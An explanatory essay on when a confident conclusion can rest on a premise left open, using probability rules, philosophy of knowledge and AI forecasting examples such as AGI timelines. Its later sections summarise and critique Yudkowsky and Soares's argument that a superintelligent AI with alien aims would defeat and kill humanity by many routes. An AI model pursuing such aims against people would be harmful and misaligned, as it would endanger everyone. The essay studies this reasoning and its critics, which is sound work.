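# Is agnosticism about a premise compatible with confident conclusions built on it?

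## What it means to leave a premise open and still draw a conclusion

To be agnostic about a claim is to consider it without accepting or rejecting it. People who are agnostic about a premise often still make confident claims that appear to depend on it, and philosophers, probability theorists and forecasters disagree about when that is reasonable. Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) contain many examples.

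The economist Tyler Cowen, in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), argues that no one can foresee AI's effects and that society should go ahead with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in the online *Resources for Part II* to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold that we can predict that AI will cause human extinction but not how it will happen. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski, debating with Tsvi in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), grants that language models do badly at truly novel work and may lack something important, yet puts the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 at about 60%. The two debaters use AGI to mean a general intelligence that can go on improving itself, which is stronger than the usual meaning of AI about as capable as people across most mental work.

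Critics have called each pair inconsistent. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accuses Cowen of moving from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* by saying that anyone can predict who will win a chess match against a top program without foreseeing its moves. Tsvi objects to Demski that people with little evidence about when AGI will arrive should spread their expectations over a long stretch of years. The question is when such a charge is right.

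### Credence and suspended judgment

Suppose Marta has a train ticket to a meeting in another city. The drivers have threatened to strike, the operator may cancel the train, and the announcements contradict one another. When a friend asks about her plans, Marta says she has no idea whether the train will run, but she will be at the meeting because a colleague is driving there and has kept a seat free for her.

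A person's credence in a claim is how confident they are that it is true, as a number from 0 to 1. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, gives 1 to someone completely sure that the claim is true, 0 to someone completely sure that it is false, and one half to someone who thinks both equally likely. Sorting people into believers, disbelievers and undecided is too crude for most purposes, as Edgington shows with three sailors. The first is virtually certain that there will be no storm and sails. The second thinks this just more likely than not and stays ashore, and the third thinks it just less likely than not. If belief means thinking something more likely than not, the first two sailors both count as believers and the third does not, although the second is much closer in outlook to the third than to the first. The numbers are an idealization, since hardly anyone's confidence is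 that exact, and Edgington warns against trusting any result that depends on small numerical differences.

A conditional credence is how confident a person is in one claim on the supposition that another is true. Supposing that the train runs, Marta is 0.98 confident of being at the meeting. Supposing that the operator cancels it, she is 0.92 confident, because the colleague's car might break down. Neither figure commits her to a view about the strike. To get from them to a plain credence that she will be at the meeting, she weights each by how likely she thinks its supposition is. With *M* for "Marta is at the meeting" and *T* for "the train runs", the rule is

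P(*M*) = P(*M* given *T*) × P(*T*) + P(*M* given not-*T*) × P(not-*T*).

If she gives the train a credence of 0.5, her credence about the meeting is 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.92 × 0.5, or 0.95. She can rationally say "no idea" about the train and "yes" about the meeting.

Marta said that she had no idea, and turning that into 0.5 takes a further step. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, uses "agnosticism" and "suspended judgment" for the same state and argues that it involves taking a stance, a kind of settled indecision, which is compatible with favouring one side a little. Merely lacking a belief is not enough. Cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgment about it. Starting to think about the question is not enough either. If the phone rings while Marta is first wondering about the strike, and she forgets the matter,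 she believes neither that the train will run nor that it won't, but she has not yet taken a stance. Marta is in fact agnostic about the train because she has read the announcements and decided to leave the matter open. Whether that state amounts to a credence somewhere in the middle of the scale is disputed.

### Premises a conclusion needs and premises that help it

If the colleague's car were unavailable and no coach or later train would get Marta there in time, "The train runs" would be a necessary premise, meaning that the conclusion could be true only if the premise were. Her credence in reaching the meeting could then be no higher than her credence in the train running. On the figures above, it would be 0.98 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5, or 0.49. If she still said that she had no idea whether the train would run but would certainly be at the meeting, her friend would be right to object.

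If Marta does have the car, "the train runs" is only a supporting premise. It raises her confidence in the conclusion from 0.92 to 0.98, but the conclusion could be true without it. The premise is worded the same way in both cases, but its role depends on whether she has another way of getting there, so a critic who wants to fault Marta has to find out about the car.

Whether a conclusion needs a premise also depends on how the conclusion is worded. "I will arrive by train" can be true only if the train runs, but "I will be at the meeting" can also be true if a colleague drives Marta there. An argument can also rely on a premise that its conclusion doesn't need. If Marta had reasoned only that the train leaves at nine and so she would be at the meeting, the strike would undermine her reasoning, but she might well still be there.

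Tsvi thinks that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas that nobody has shown current systems to contain. Demski replies, among other things, that AI without much creativity could take over the laborious part of research, leaving human engineers freer to find those ideas. If so, AGI by 2030 does not require the labs to have every idea already, but someone must still find the missing ones in time.

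### Belief, forecast and decision

The word "confident" may describe a belief, a forecast or a decision, and the charge of inconsistency often depends on confusing them.

Marta is confident that she will be at the meeting, meaning that she believes it will happen. Confidence in a probability is different. Suppose she learns that on strike days over the past ten years the operator has run almost exactly half of its trains. She can now be very confident that the nine o'clock has a 50% chance of running, but she is no more confident than before that it will run. Similarly, Alexander puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33% and presents the figure as the product of long thought, while saying that people survive in most futures. Reporting that Alexander confidently expects extinction would confuse confidence in the probability with belief that extinction will happen.

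Deciding how to act requires even less belief. Edgington imagines a patient whose disease has one known treatment, with a 40% success rate and no ill effects. The patient does not believe that the treatment will work but has good reason to take it. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, similarly describes a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. An eruption is unlikely, but the mayor would be irresponsible to act as if it will not happen. In both cases, whether firm action is justified depends on the stakes as well as the probability.

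Cowen's "we should take the plunge" is a recommendation, whereas Alexander objects to a prediction that things will turn out well. Cowen's essay partly mixes the two, since Cowen also expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad. In Demski's case, it is Tsvi who calls a forecast of 60% "confident". A confident conclusion is ordinarily one held with high credence, say 90% or more, and a forecast of 60% leaves a 40% chance of being wrong. Tsvi objects that a figure above 50% is far too high for the evidence. Tsvi would still have disagreed with a forecast of 15%, but would have found it much less strange.

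### What an AI timeline is

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level. In conversation, people usually reduce it to a single year, which loses most of the information in the distribution.

Daniel Kokotajlo is a good example because he is known for expecting advanced AI soon. He leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and co-wrote its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Ord describes a distribution that Kokotajlo published for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode, or single most likely year, is 2028, yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. The median, the date by which he gives a 50% chance, is in 2030. The middle 80% of the distribution runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, and another 10% lies after that. The distribution is skewed because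 the event cannot happen in the past but could happen very late, so the probability is concentrated in the next few years and then declines over decades.

A second forecaster could share that 2030 median but put nearly all the probability between 2029 and 2031. The two would give the same answer to "When do you expect it?" but ought to plan differently. If it still hadn't happened by 2035, the second would be astonished and Kokotajlo would not. Ord thinks that a policymaker who really understood Kokotajlo's curve would sum it up as having no idea when it will happen, and that this is a better summary than "four years", though it understates how informative the curve is. Even a curve this wide supports some confident conclusions. It puts the chance of arrival within a year at about 10%, so Kokotajlo could have said "nobody knows when, but probably not in the next twelve months" with a credence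 of 0.9, though he could not have said "nobody knows when, but by 2028" with nearly as much confidence.

Newspapers have made this mistake. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complain that articles in the *Guardian* and elsewhere implied they had been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Some articles also compared the group's old modal year with a newer median. That exaggerates how much the forecasts changed, because the mode comes before the median in a distribution with a long late tail.

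The median of a forecast and its spread can also change separately. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter. By August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, their dates had hardly changed but they had become somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo's reason was that three methods of extrapolation, based on the speed-up AI gives programmers, company revenue and the length of the coding tasks AI can do, gave nearly the same answer. Halstead, however, widened the model's forecast. He thought its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident,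 and lowered them to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubles the probability left for dates after 2035.

The August figures are also conditional credences. The three authors now forecast when each milestone would arrive if development went as fast as is technically feasible, and they no longer try to estimate how likely governments are to slow it down. Halstead's 60%, like Marta's 0.98, is therefore a credence on a supposition. Anyone who wants the chance that an automated coder will actually exist by 2030 also needs a view on whether development will go that fast, but Halstead can stand by the 60% without having one.

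### The main answers

On one view, a conclusion is no firmer than what it rests on, so anyone who leaves a necessary premise open must leave the conclusion open too. On another, a conclusion can be firm while a premise stays open, provided the conclusion is likely whether the premise is true or false. Some philosophers hold that suspending judgment is a different kind of state from having a middling credence. If they are right, we cannot show that an agnostic is mistaken by arithmetic on credences alone.

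People also disagree on narrower questions. Alexander holds that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50%, while others hold that ignorance supports no single number. Some people score a long argument by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, but critics say this can make a sound conclusion look improbable. When nobody can test a premise before the event, some would wait for decisive evidence. Ord answers that with AI, such evidence is unlikely to come before the events do, so people have to plan for the whole range of credible dates.

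## The view that a conclusion is no firmer than what it rests on

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, in *Of Reasoning* (1785), compares an argument to a chain. He holds that the evidence for the last conclusion can be no greater than the evidence for the weakest link, however strong the others are. On Reid's account, strict demonstration, as in mathematics, has no degrees and leaves no room for a false conclusion. The rule therefore matters for reasoning from premises that are only probable, which includes nearly all reasoning about the future.

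The idea behind the rule is that inference adds no evidence about the world and only carries the premises' support over to the conclusion. Suppose a forecaster has no idea whether AGI will arrive before 2035, yet argues that it will, that firms will adopt it quickly, and that most office jobs will therefore be gone by 2040. Good evidence about how quickly firms adopt new tools can't make up for the missing evidence about AGI, so the forecaster seems to have no grounds for confidence in the prediction about jobs.

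A story from Edgington helps to show how much of this view the mathematics supports. According to a notice, Smith is ill and either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. John, a student, is on his way there when he meets Bright hurrying the other way to an appointment. He infers that Dullard will be the lecturer and goes to the pub, where his friend Mary asks how he can be sure of his premises. John says he can't be completely sure, since the notice might be wrong, and Bright might have been lying or might have a twin. But he argues that both premises are very likely and that the argument is valid, meaning that if the premises are true the conclusion must be too, so the conclusion must also be very likely.

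Mary tells him that this doesn't follow. In a lottery with a million tickets, it is very probable that ticket 1 won't win, and equally probable for each of the others. Together, these million claims entail that no ticket will win, which is practically certain to be false. Even John's conclusion has more chances of being wrong than either of his two premises, because it fails if the notice is mistaken or if Bright turns up after all. Mary decides that logic is useless for reasoning from uncertain information. Then Jane, who is writing a thesis on probability, arrives and shows them that doubts about the premises can add up, but the conclusion can't be more doubtful than their sum.

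### How doubts add up

Jane defines the uncertainty of a claim as one minus its probability, so a claim with a probability of 0.99 has an uncertainty of 0.01. In a valid argument, the conclusion's uncertainty cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties.

1. Take an argument with one premise, *A*, which entails the conclusion *C*. *C* can be true together with *A* or without it, so P(*C*) = P(*A* and *C*) + P(not-*A* and *C*). Since *A* cannot be true without *C*, P(*A* and *C*) is just P(*A*). P(*C*) is therefore P(*A*) plus something that is at least zero, so P(*C*) ≥ P(*A*). It would be absurd, for instance, to think a figure more likely to be square than to have four sides.
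2. An argument with several premises is equivalent to an argument with one long premise, "*A* and *B* and so on".
3. "*A* and *B*" is false only if *A* is false or *B* is false. Adding *u*(*A*) and *u*(*B*) counts twice the cases where both are false, so *u*(*A* and *B*) = *u*(*A*) + *u*(*B*) − P(not-*A* and not-*B*). That cannot be more than *u*(*A*) + *u*(*B*).
4. For a third premise, treat "*A* and *B*" as a single claim and repeat the third step, and so on for as many premises as there are.

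The result is

*u*(*C*) ≤ *u*(*A*₁) + *u*(*A*₂) + … + *u*(*A*ₙ).

Jane illustrates the third step with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. Laid end to end, the matches measure 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7 to fit lengthwise into the box. If the lengths of the matches are the probabilities of two premises, the overlap is the probability that both are true. A conclusion that follows from premises with probabilities of 90% and 80% is therefore at least 70% likely. If John thinks each of his premises is at least 99% likely, he is committed to thinking it at least 98% likely that Dullard is lecturing.

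In John's case the doubts add up in full, as Mary suspected. Assuming Dullard and Bright don't both lecture, either Dullard does, Bright does, or neither does. The notice is wrong only if neither lectures, and John is wrong about Bright only if Bright lectures. These errors can't both occur, so if each has a 1% chance, the chance that Dullard is lecturing is exactly 98%.

The guarantee holds only if the argument is valid. If someone thinks it 90% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% likely that John will get a higher mark than Sue, they must think it at least 70% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. There is no such guarantee if the same figures are for tennis matches, because Mary can beat John and John can beat Sue while Sue beats Mary. Someone could consistently accept both figures and give Mary no chance against Sue.

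Edgington credits the philosopher Ernest Adams with first recognising the importance of this feature of valid arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) also presents the theorem as Adams's, but adds that Patrick Suppes first established it in 1966.

The theorem also explains the lottery. Each claim that a particular ticket will lose has an uncertainty of one in a million, and a million of those add up to 1, so the premises guarantee nothing about whether every ticket will lose. Similarly, an author can believe each statement in a book and still be sure that there is a mistake in it somewhere. With fewer premises, the size of each doubt matters a great deal. Ten premises at 99% guarantee a conclusion at 90%, whereas ten premises at 90% guarantee nothing. (Multiplying the probabilities of the steps, another common way to score a long argument, gives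 a single estimate instead of a worst case.)

All this assumes that a person's confidence should obey the rules of probability, and Mary asks why it should. Edgington answers with a race between three horses, exactly one of which will win. Suppose Mary gives each horse a probability of one half. By that estimate, she could reasonably accept a bet that pays her £12 if horse A wins and costs her £10 if it loses, and the same bet on B and on C. Whichever horse wins, she gains £12 once and loses £10 twice, so she is certain to lose £8. Her mistake was to give a probability of one half to each of three outcomes when only one can happen.

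### A floor under the conclusion

As an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, Adams's results give only a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion. If the one premise of a valid argument has a probability of 0.5, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.5, and it may be as high as 1. Someone might give only a 10% chance that the tile under a cloth is square and still be certain that it has four sides, because every tile in the shop does. A critic who tells them that their conclusion can be no more probable than their premise has mistaken the lower bound for an upper bound.

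Reid's rule is true of what an argument can guarantee by itself. The argument guarantees that its conclusion is at least as probable as all the premises being true together, and that probability can't exceed the probability of the least likely premise, just as the overlap in Jane's matchbox can't be longer than the shorter match. But a conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. The image of a chain makes this easy to forget, because a weight hanging from a chain falls when any link breaks.

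Adding up the doubts about every premise can also set the floor for a conclusion's probability too low, because the conclusion may not need all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an abstract example that fits Marta, the traveller whose train may not run. Suppose she argues that the meeting will take place, the train will run, her colleague will drive, and the weather will be fine, so the meeting will take place and she will have a way to get there. If the uncertainties of the four premises are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, they add up to 9/11, which guarantees the conclusion a probability of only 2/11. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the weather, and without that premise the total falls to 5/11. Marta also needs only one way of travelling, and the chance that train and car both fail is at most the 2/11 chance that the train fails. Adding the 1/11 for the meeting gives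 a total uncertainty of at most 3/11, so the conclusion is at least 8/11 likely.

### When the premise caps the conclusion

A premise limits confidence when the entailment runs the other way, from the conclusion to the premise. If *C* can be true only when *p* is true, the first step of Jane's proof applies with the roles exchanged, and

P(*C*) ≤ P(*p*).

A conclusion that requires a premise to be true can't be more probable than that premise. This is the part of the view that the mathematics fully supports. Anyone who shares Kokotajlo's 27% probability for expert-level AI by 2028 can give at most 27% to the claim that such AI will be running most scientific laboratories by then, however sure they are that laboratories would adopt it at once.

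A premise is often necessary for a conclusion only if some background assumption holds. Marta needs the train to get to her meeting, for example, only if there is no coach to that city. If the assumption might be false, the cap on confidence in the conclusion rises by the probability that the conclusion is true and the premise false. If there is a 0.5 chance that the train runs, and a 0.04 chance that it doesn't but she gets there anyway, Marta can be up to 0.54 confident of being at the meeting.

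The rule that yielded Marta's 0.95, which mathematicians call the law of total probability, covers premises of every kind and follows from the same reasoning. *C* is true either together with *p* or without it, so

P(*C*) = P(*C* and *p*) + P(*C* and not-*p*).

By definition, P(*C* given *p*) is P(*C* and *p*) divided by P(*p*), so the first term equals P(*C* given *p*) × P(*p*). Likewise, the second term equals P(*C* given not-*p*) × P(not-*p*), which is zero when *p* is necessary for *C*.

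Suppose someone gives a premise a credence of 0.5 and the conclusion a credence of 0.9. In the most favorable case for them, the premise guarantees the conclusion, so P(*C* given *p*) is 1. The cases where the premise is true then contribute 0.5 to the conclusion's probability. The remaining 0.4 has to come from the cases where the premise is false, which have a total probability of 0.5, so P(*C* given not-*p*) must be 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. The conclusion therefore has to be at least 80% likely even if the premise is false. If the premise makes the conclusion only 95% likely, that figure rises to 85%.

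The table gives the lowest credence a person can have in the conclusion, supposing the premise is false, while still being 0.9 confident in the conclusion overall.

| Credence in the premise | If the premise guarantees the conclusion | If the premise makes the conclusion 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |

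People who call a premise an open question rarely mean that its probability is exactly 0.5. They may mean anything from 0.25 to 0.75. At 0.75, they can be 0.9 confident in the conclusion only if they would still think it at least 60% likely on learning that the premise was false. At 0.25, they would have to think it at least about 87% likely. A critic can therefore check whether agnosticism about the premise fits with confidence in the conclusion, without settling the premise, by asking how likely the speaker would think the conclusion if the premise turned out to be false.

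Less confident conclusions are much easier to defend. Suppose someone shares Demski's 60% for AGI by 2030 and gives 50% to the premise that today's methods aren't missing any important idea. If they think AGI is certain to arrive by 2030 when the premise is true, they need only a 20% chance of it arriving by then when an idea is missing. If they think the premise makes AGI by 2030 only 80% likely, they need 40%. Much of the disagreement between Demski and Tsvi is about whether researchers could find a missing idea that quickly, so the arithmetic shows how much the forecast requires but doesn't settle their dispute.

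### Whether knowledge needs known premises

The view also has a version about knowledge. Someone who is agnostic about a premise does not claim to know it. If people can know a conclusion by inference only when they know the premises, that person cannot claim to know a conclusion they infer from that premise, however likely the conclusion is.

Philosophers call this principle counter-closure, a name from Luzzi's *Counter-Closure* (2010). Ball and Blome-Tillmann, in *Counter Closure and Knowledge despite Falsehood*, formulate it as the claim that if someone knows a conclusion, and believes it solely on the basis of a competent deduction from certain premises, then they know those premises. The principle doesn't require Marta to know that the train will run, because her belief that she will be at the meeting rests partly on her colleague's car and not solely on the train.

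Ball and Blome-Tillmann derive the principle from the idea that only knowledge can justify a belief. Suppose a person knows a conclusion and bases it wholly on one premise. Their belief in the conclusion must be justified to count as knowledge, and only their belief in the premise can justify it. If only knowledge can justify a belief, they must also know the premise. Philosophers who think a well-supported but false belief can justify another belief will reject the argument's assumption that only knowledge can do so.

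The philosopher Ted Warfield published a well-known counterexample to this view in 2005. A speaker carefully counts the audience, arrives at 53, and infers that 100 copies of a handout will be enough. Only 52 people are present, but one changed seats during the count and the speaker counted that person twice. The premise is false, so the speaker can't know it, yet the speaker seems to know that there are enough copies. In another of Warfield's cases, a man reads 2:58 on his watch and infers that he isn't late for a meeting at seven, but the time is 2:56.

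Non-philosophers also have this reaction. In *Knowledge From Falsehood*, Turri reports an experiment on such cases, including one where a fan takes an actress's green dress to be blue and infers that it isn't red. Participants said the character knew the true conclusion, even though they judged the premise false and unknown.

Luzzi (2019), in *Inferential Knowledge from Unknown Truth*, considers premises that are true but that the person doesn't know. Ingrid shares a house with Humphrey, who likes television but can't bear football and goes to his room whenever it comes on. He is also agoraphobic and almost never goes out, and if something such as a fire did drive him out, Ingrid would be aware of it. She knows none of this about him. One evening during the World Cup, when nearly every programme is about football, Humphrey switches on the television during the only minute of the day without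 any. Ingrid, in the conservatory, notices that the television is on and infers that Humphrey is in the lounge, and from this that he is in the house. She is right about the lounge only by luck, since at almost any other minute he would have left the room. But she could hardly have been wrong that he was in the house, and Luzzi thinks it plausible that she knows this.

*Defeating Luzzi's dilemma* contends that Ingrid doesn't know that Humphrey is in the house either. If she learned about the World Cup and his dislike of football, she would lose her reason to believe he is in the lounge, and with it her reason to believe he is in the house. Learning of his agoraphobia would then give her a new reason to believe he is in the house, but it would not restore the old one. Luzzi had argued in 2010 that a case of this kind leaves only three options, all uncomfortable: counter-closure is false, the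 case is a new kind of justified true belief that isn't knowledge, or philosophers have misdiagnosed some of the standard examples of such beliefs.

### Looking for the weaker premise

Ball and Blome-Tillmann agree that the speaker with the handouts knows there are enough, but deny that this knowledge comes from the false premise. The speaker also tacitly believes that there are 53 people in the room, give or take a few. That belief is true, the speaker knows it, and together with the fact that 53 is far below 100 it is enough for the conclusion. They test this by imagining that someone who has counted the room fifteen times tells the speaker that the number is certainly not 53. The speaker would not start to worry about the handouts, so the belief that there are enough cannot have rested on the exact figure. Montminy argues similarly in *Knowledge Despite Falsehood* that the man with the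 watch needs only the premise that it is three o'clock, give or take fifteen minutes.

Sometimes, however, the conclusion does depend on the exact figure. In another of Ball and Blome-Tillmann's cases, Bill lives in Pittsburgh and is about to visit Toronto in March. He looks up the average low, −5 degrees Celsius, and tries to convert it to Fahrenheit. He misremembers the formula and presses the wrong keys, and the two mistakes give him 18 degrees, so he decides to take his winter coat. He is right to take it, but he doesn't know that he will need it. With the wrong formula and the right keys, he would have got 49 degrees and left the coat at home. Bill has no reliable rough idea of the temperature apart from his figure, so nothing else supports his conclusion.

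This account seems, awkwardly, to make the speaker's reasoning depend on whether the count was right. If 53 people had been present, we would naturally say that the speaker reasoned from the number 53. Ball and Blome-Tillmann can answer that the rough belief supports the conclusion in both cases, since one person more or less would not worry the speaker. Their later paper, *Inferential Knowledge, Counter Closure, and Cognition*, uses psychological research on implicit reasoning to show that people do rely on unspoken premises in this way. The account is harder to apply to Ingrid, because Luzzi stipulates that she has no other route to her conclusion. Baggio, in *Knowledge from Falsehoods Reconsidered*, rejects counter-closure altogether, but thinks its critics have usually mistakenly assumed that a person's entitlement to a belief depends only on what is in their own mind.

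The unspoken premise also matters for probability, whoever is right about knowledge. "Exactly 53" entails "53 give or take five", so by the first step of Jane's proof the rough claim is at least as probable as the exact one, and usually far more so. Suppose the speaker is 70% sure that the count is exactly right and 99.9% sure that it is within five. Reasoning from the exact number leaves up to 30% uncertainty about the handouts, while reasoning from the rough number leaves at most 0.1%. Because both limits apply to the same conclusion, the speaker can be at least 99.9% sure of it despite real doubt about the exact count.

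Before objecting that a confident conclusion rests on an open premise, one should look for the weakest premise that would still support it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's chess example, that premise is only that the program plays far better than its opponent. Their prediction of human extinction likewise doesn't depend on any particular account of how AI would cause it, so doubts about one such account do little to weaken the prediction. It does need a more general premise about what a superintelligent AI could do and would be likely to do, and that premise may be false.

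The handout test also applies to forecasts. Suppose someone says that AGI will arrive in 2029, so children now starting school will spend their working lives alongside it. Now suppose they learn that it will certainly not arrive in 2029. If they have good reasons to expect it by 2040, they can drop the date and keep the conclusion about the children. But if they got 2040 only by taking 2029 from a single trend and adding some years for safety, and the trend turns out to be an error, they are in the same position as Bill. Even if the prediction comes true, they did not know that it would.

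## The view that a conclusion can be firm because it holds either way

Marta can leave the strike an open question because her colleague's car will probably get her to the meeting even if the train doesn't run. Her conclusion is robust, meaning that it is likely whether the disputed premise is true or false. Many people defend confident claims about AI this way. By the total-probability rule, a conclusion that is at least 90% likely on either supposition is at least 90% likely overall, so nobody needs a credence in the premise. The hard part is showing that the conclusion is that likely on both suppositions.

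### Several routes to one outcome

Suppose Marta could travel by train, by coach or in her colleague's car, and gives each a 50% chance of getting her there. If the three are independent, so that the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the others will work, the chance that all of them fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. At least one therefore has an 87.5% chance of working, so she can be fairly confident of arriving even though she is quite unsure about each option.

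Now suppose that the only threat is a snowstorm, which would close the railway and the roads together. Either all three routes work or none does, so her chance of arriving is 50%, and the coach and the car don't improve on the train alone. The separate probabilities only set limits on the chance that at least one route works. It can't be lower than the chance of the most likely route or higher than the sum of all their chances (or 100%, if the sum is greater). With three routes at 50%, it can be anything from 50% to 100%. It would reach 100% if, say, the coach ran on exactly the days when the trains didn't.

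Most real cases fall between independence and complete dependence. Suppose every route needs clear weather, and that in clear weather the routes succeed or fail independently. In the table, each route has a 50% chance of success overall, and the chance of clear weather varies.

| Chance of clear weather | Chance of each route in clear weather | At least one of three routes works | At least one of ten routes works |
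|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.999 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Clear weather is a necessary premise here, so the conclusion can't be more probable than clear weather is. If the chance of clear weather is 0.8, seven more ways of travelling raise Marta's chance of arriving from 0.76 to 0.80, and a hundred more would not raise it above that.

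Attacking the routes one at a time is therefore an inefficient way to weaken the conclusion. Ruling out one of three independent routes only lowers the total from 87.5% to 75%. Cutting every route's chance from 50% to 25% lowers it to about 58%. Showing that all three depend on the same doubtful condition can lower it to 50%, even if the critic accepts the original figure for every route.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares describe many separate ways a superintelligent AI could defeat humanity. Quirk points out in a review of the book, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, that only one of them has to work. But each also requires an AI that would use its power against people, and Quirk is less persuaded of that. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of such an AI can't be more than 50% confident that AI will defeat humanity in any of these ways,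 and adding more ways doesn't raise that limit.

Separate lines of evidence can share a weakness too. Kokotajlo, for example, became more confident in his dates because extrapolations from three trends nearly agreed. Their agreement helps protect him against a mistake in any one of them, such as a poor measure of the length of coding tasks AI can complete. It protects him much less if all three trends depend on companies buying ever more computing power and that spending stalls.

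We can check whether routes depend on each other by imagining that we learn one has failed and asking how this would affect the others. If Marta hears that her train is cancelled because of the strike, she has no reason to worry about the coach, but if it is cancelled because of snow, she does. A forecaster might expect AGI by 2040 either from larger versions of today's systems or from some new idea. If the larger systems fell short because they lacked an important ability, researchers would still have the money to look for the new idea, and perhaps more reason to. If they fell short because investors had stopped paying for them, the search for new ideas would probably suffer too.

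### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares have another reason for thinking that their conclusion holds even if the details are unknown. In *Resources for Introduction*, they distinguish hard predictions from easy ones under the heading "Hard Calls and Easy Calls." In a passage that Quirk quotes, they imagine someone buying a lottery ticket. They don't know which numbers the buyer will choose or which will come up, but they can predict very confidently that the ticket will lose. Similarly, nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it drops into hot water, but the ice will certainly melt. In both cases, almost every possible course of events has the same outcome. They think good forecasting consists largely of finding questions about the future that are easy in this way.

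They apply this to their own book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose second part tells a story of an AI that kills everyone. On its website, they say the story isn't a prediction. Each turn may seem plausible, but the whole sequence soon becomes very unlikely. (Ten independent details with an 80% chance each have only an 11% chance of all being right.) They believe the ending is more predictable because "many paths lead to the same destination", and at several points they offer alternatives to show that the story would end badly whichever way it went.

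In an example involving intelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* how a chess player who knows all the rules can foresee a win for the program Stockfish but not the moves that determine it. They resolve the apparent paradox by pointing out that the player's belief about the result doesn't come from adding up guesses about moves. When a much stronger opponent makes a surprising move, a sensible player concludes that they have missed something about the position. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to AI acting in the world, holding that the smarter it is, the harder it is to predict what it will do and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve whatever it is aiming for.

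The general point is sound, and it also applies to timing. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it will still be there in an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Someone who says "nobody knows when, but certainly within the hour" is being consistent. The same goes for "nobody knows when AGI will come, but it will come this century", provided the speaker has a basis for that limit comparable to the half-life.

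Physicists know half-lives because they have measured the decay of enormous numbers of atoms. People have also watched a lot of ice melt and seen Stockfish win many games, but nobody has seen what happens after someone builds a superintelligent AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) agree that demanding an observed case would be unreasonable, but they argue that such a prediction is credible only if it follows from a theory supported by evidence. People also disagree about whether anyone can test Yudkowsky and Soares's theory before the event.

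Theories can reach beyond observed cases. The "easy calls" that Quirk collects from the book include the claim that if something looks possible under the laws of physics, someone will eventually do it, and a prediction, which the book dates to 1975, that future chess programs would not throw away their queens. These are reasonable examples, but nobody can work out a success rate from them without an equally careful search for easy calls that turned out wrong. The book does mention one from 1972, when anyone would have predicted that Vesna Vulović would die when her plane crashed, but she survived. Quirk also complains that the comparison with physics suggests the kind of certainty people have about laws of nature, which is probably more than Yudkowsky and Soares have about AI.

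Even if a superintelligent AI would reliably get what it was aiming for, that wouldn't mean people would die. We know that Stockfish aims to win at chess, because its programmers built it to, and that the game starts with equal sides. Most club players would think they had a good chance of beating Stockfish if it had to start without its queen and most of its other pieces. To predict extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares need to add that an AI would very probably have aims that leave no room for people, and that people would have no advantage large enough to stop it. They argue for both, and their reason for the first is that a mature AI's preferences are practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely" to match our own.

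Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, objects that this argument treats a count of possibilities as a probability. Creationists argue similarly that because only a tiny fraction of possible proteins do anything useful, evolution could never have found one. But evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than picking them at random. The proteins people use to see red and green, for example, are about 96% alike. Gyges thinks AI developers are in a similar position, since they start from existing systems and from data that is mostly about human beings and their concerns. If so, the number of terrible minds that could exist in principle is weak evidence about the chance of building one.

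Barnett and colleagues make much the same point about a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. One could list many possible motives, including a plan to poison everyone, and perhaps most of them would be unkind, but the length of the list wouldn't alarm anyone.

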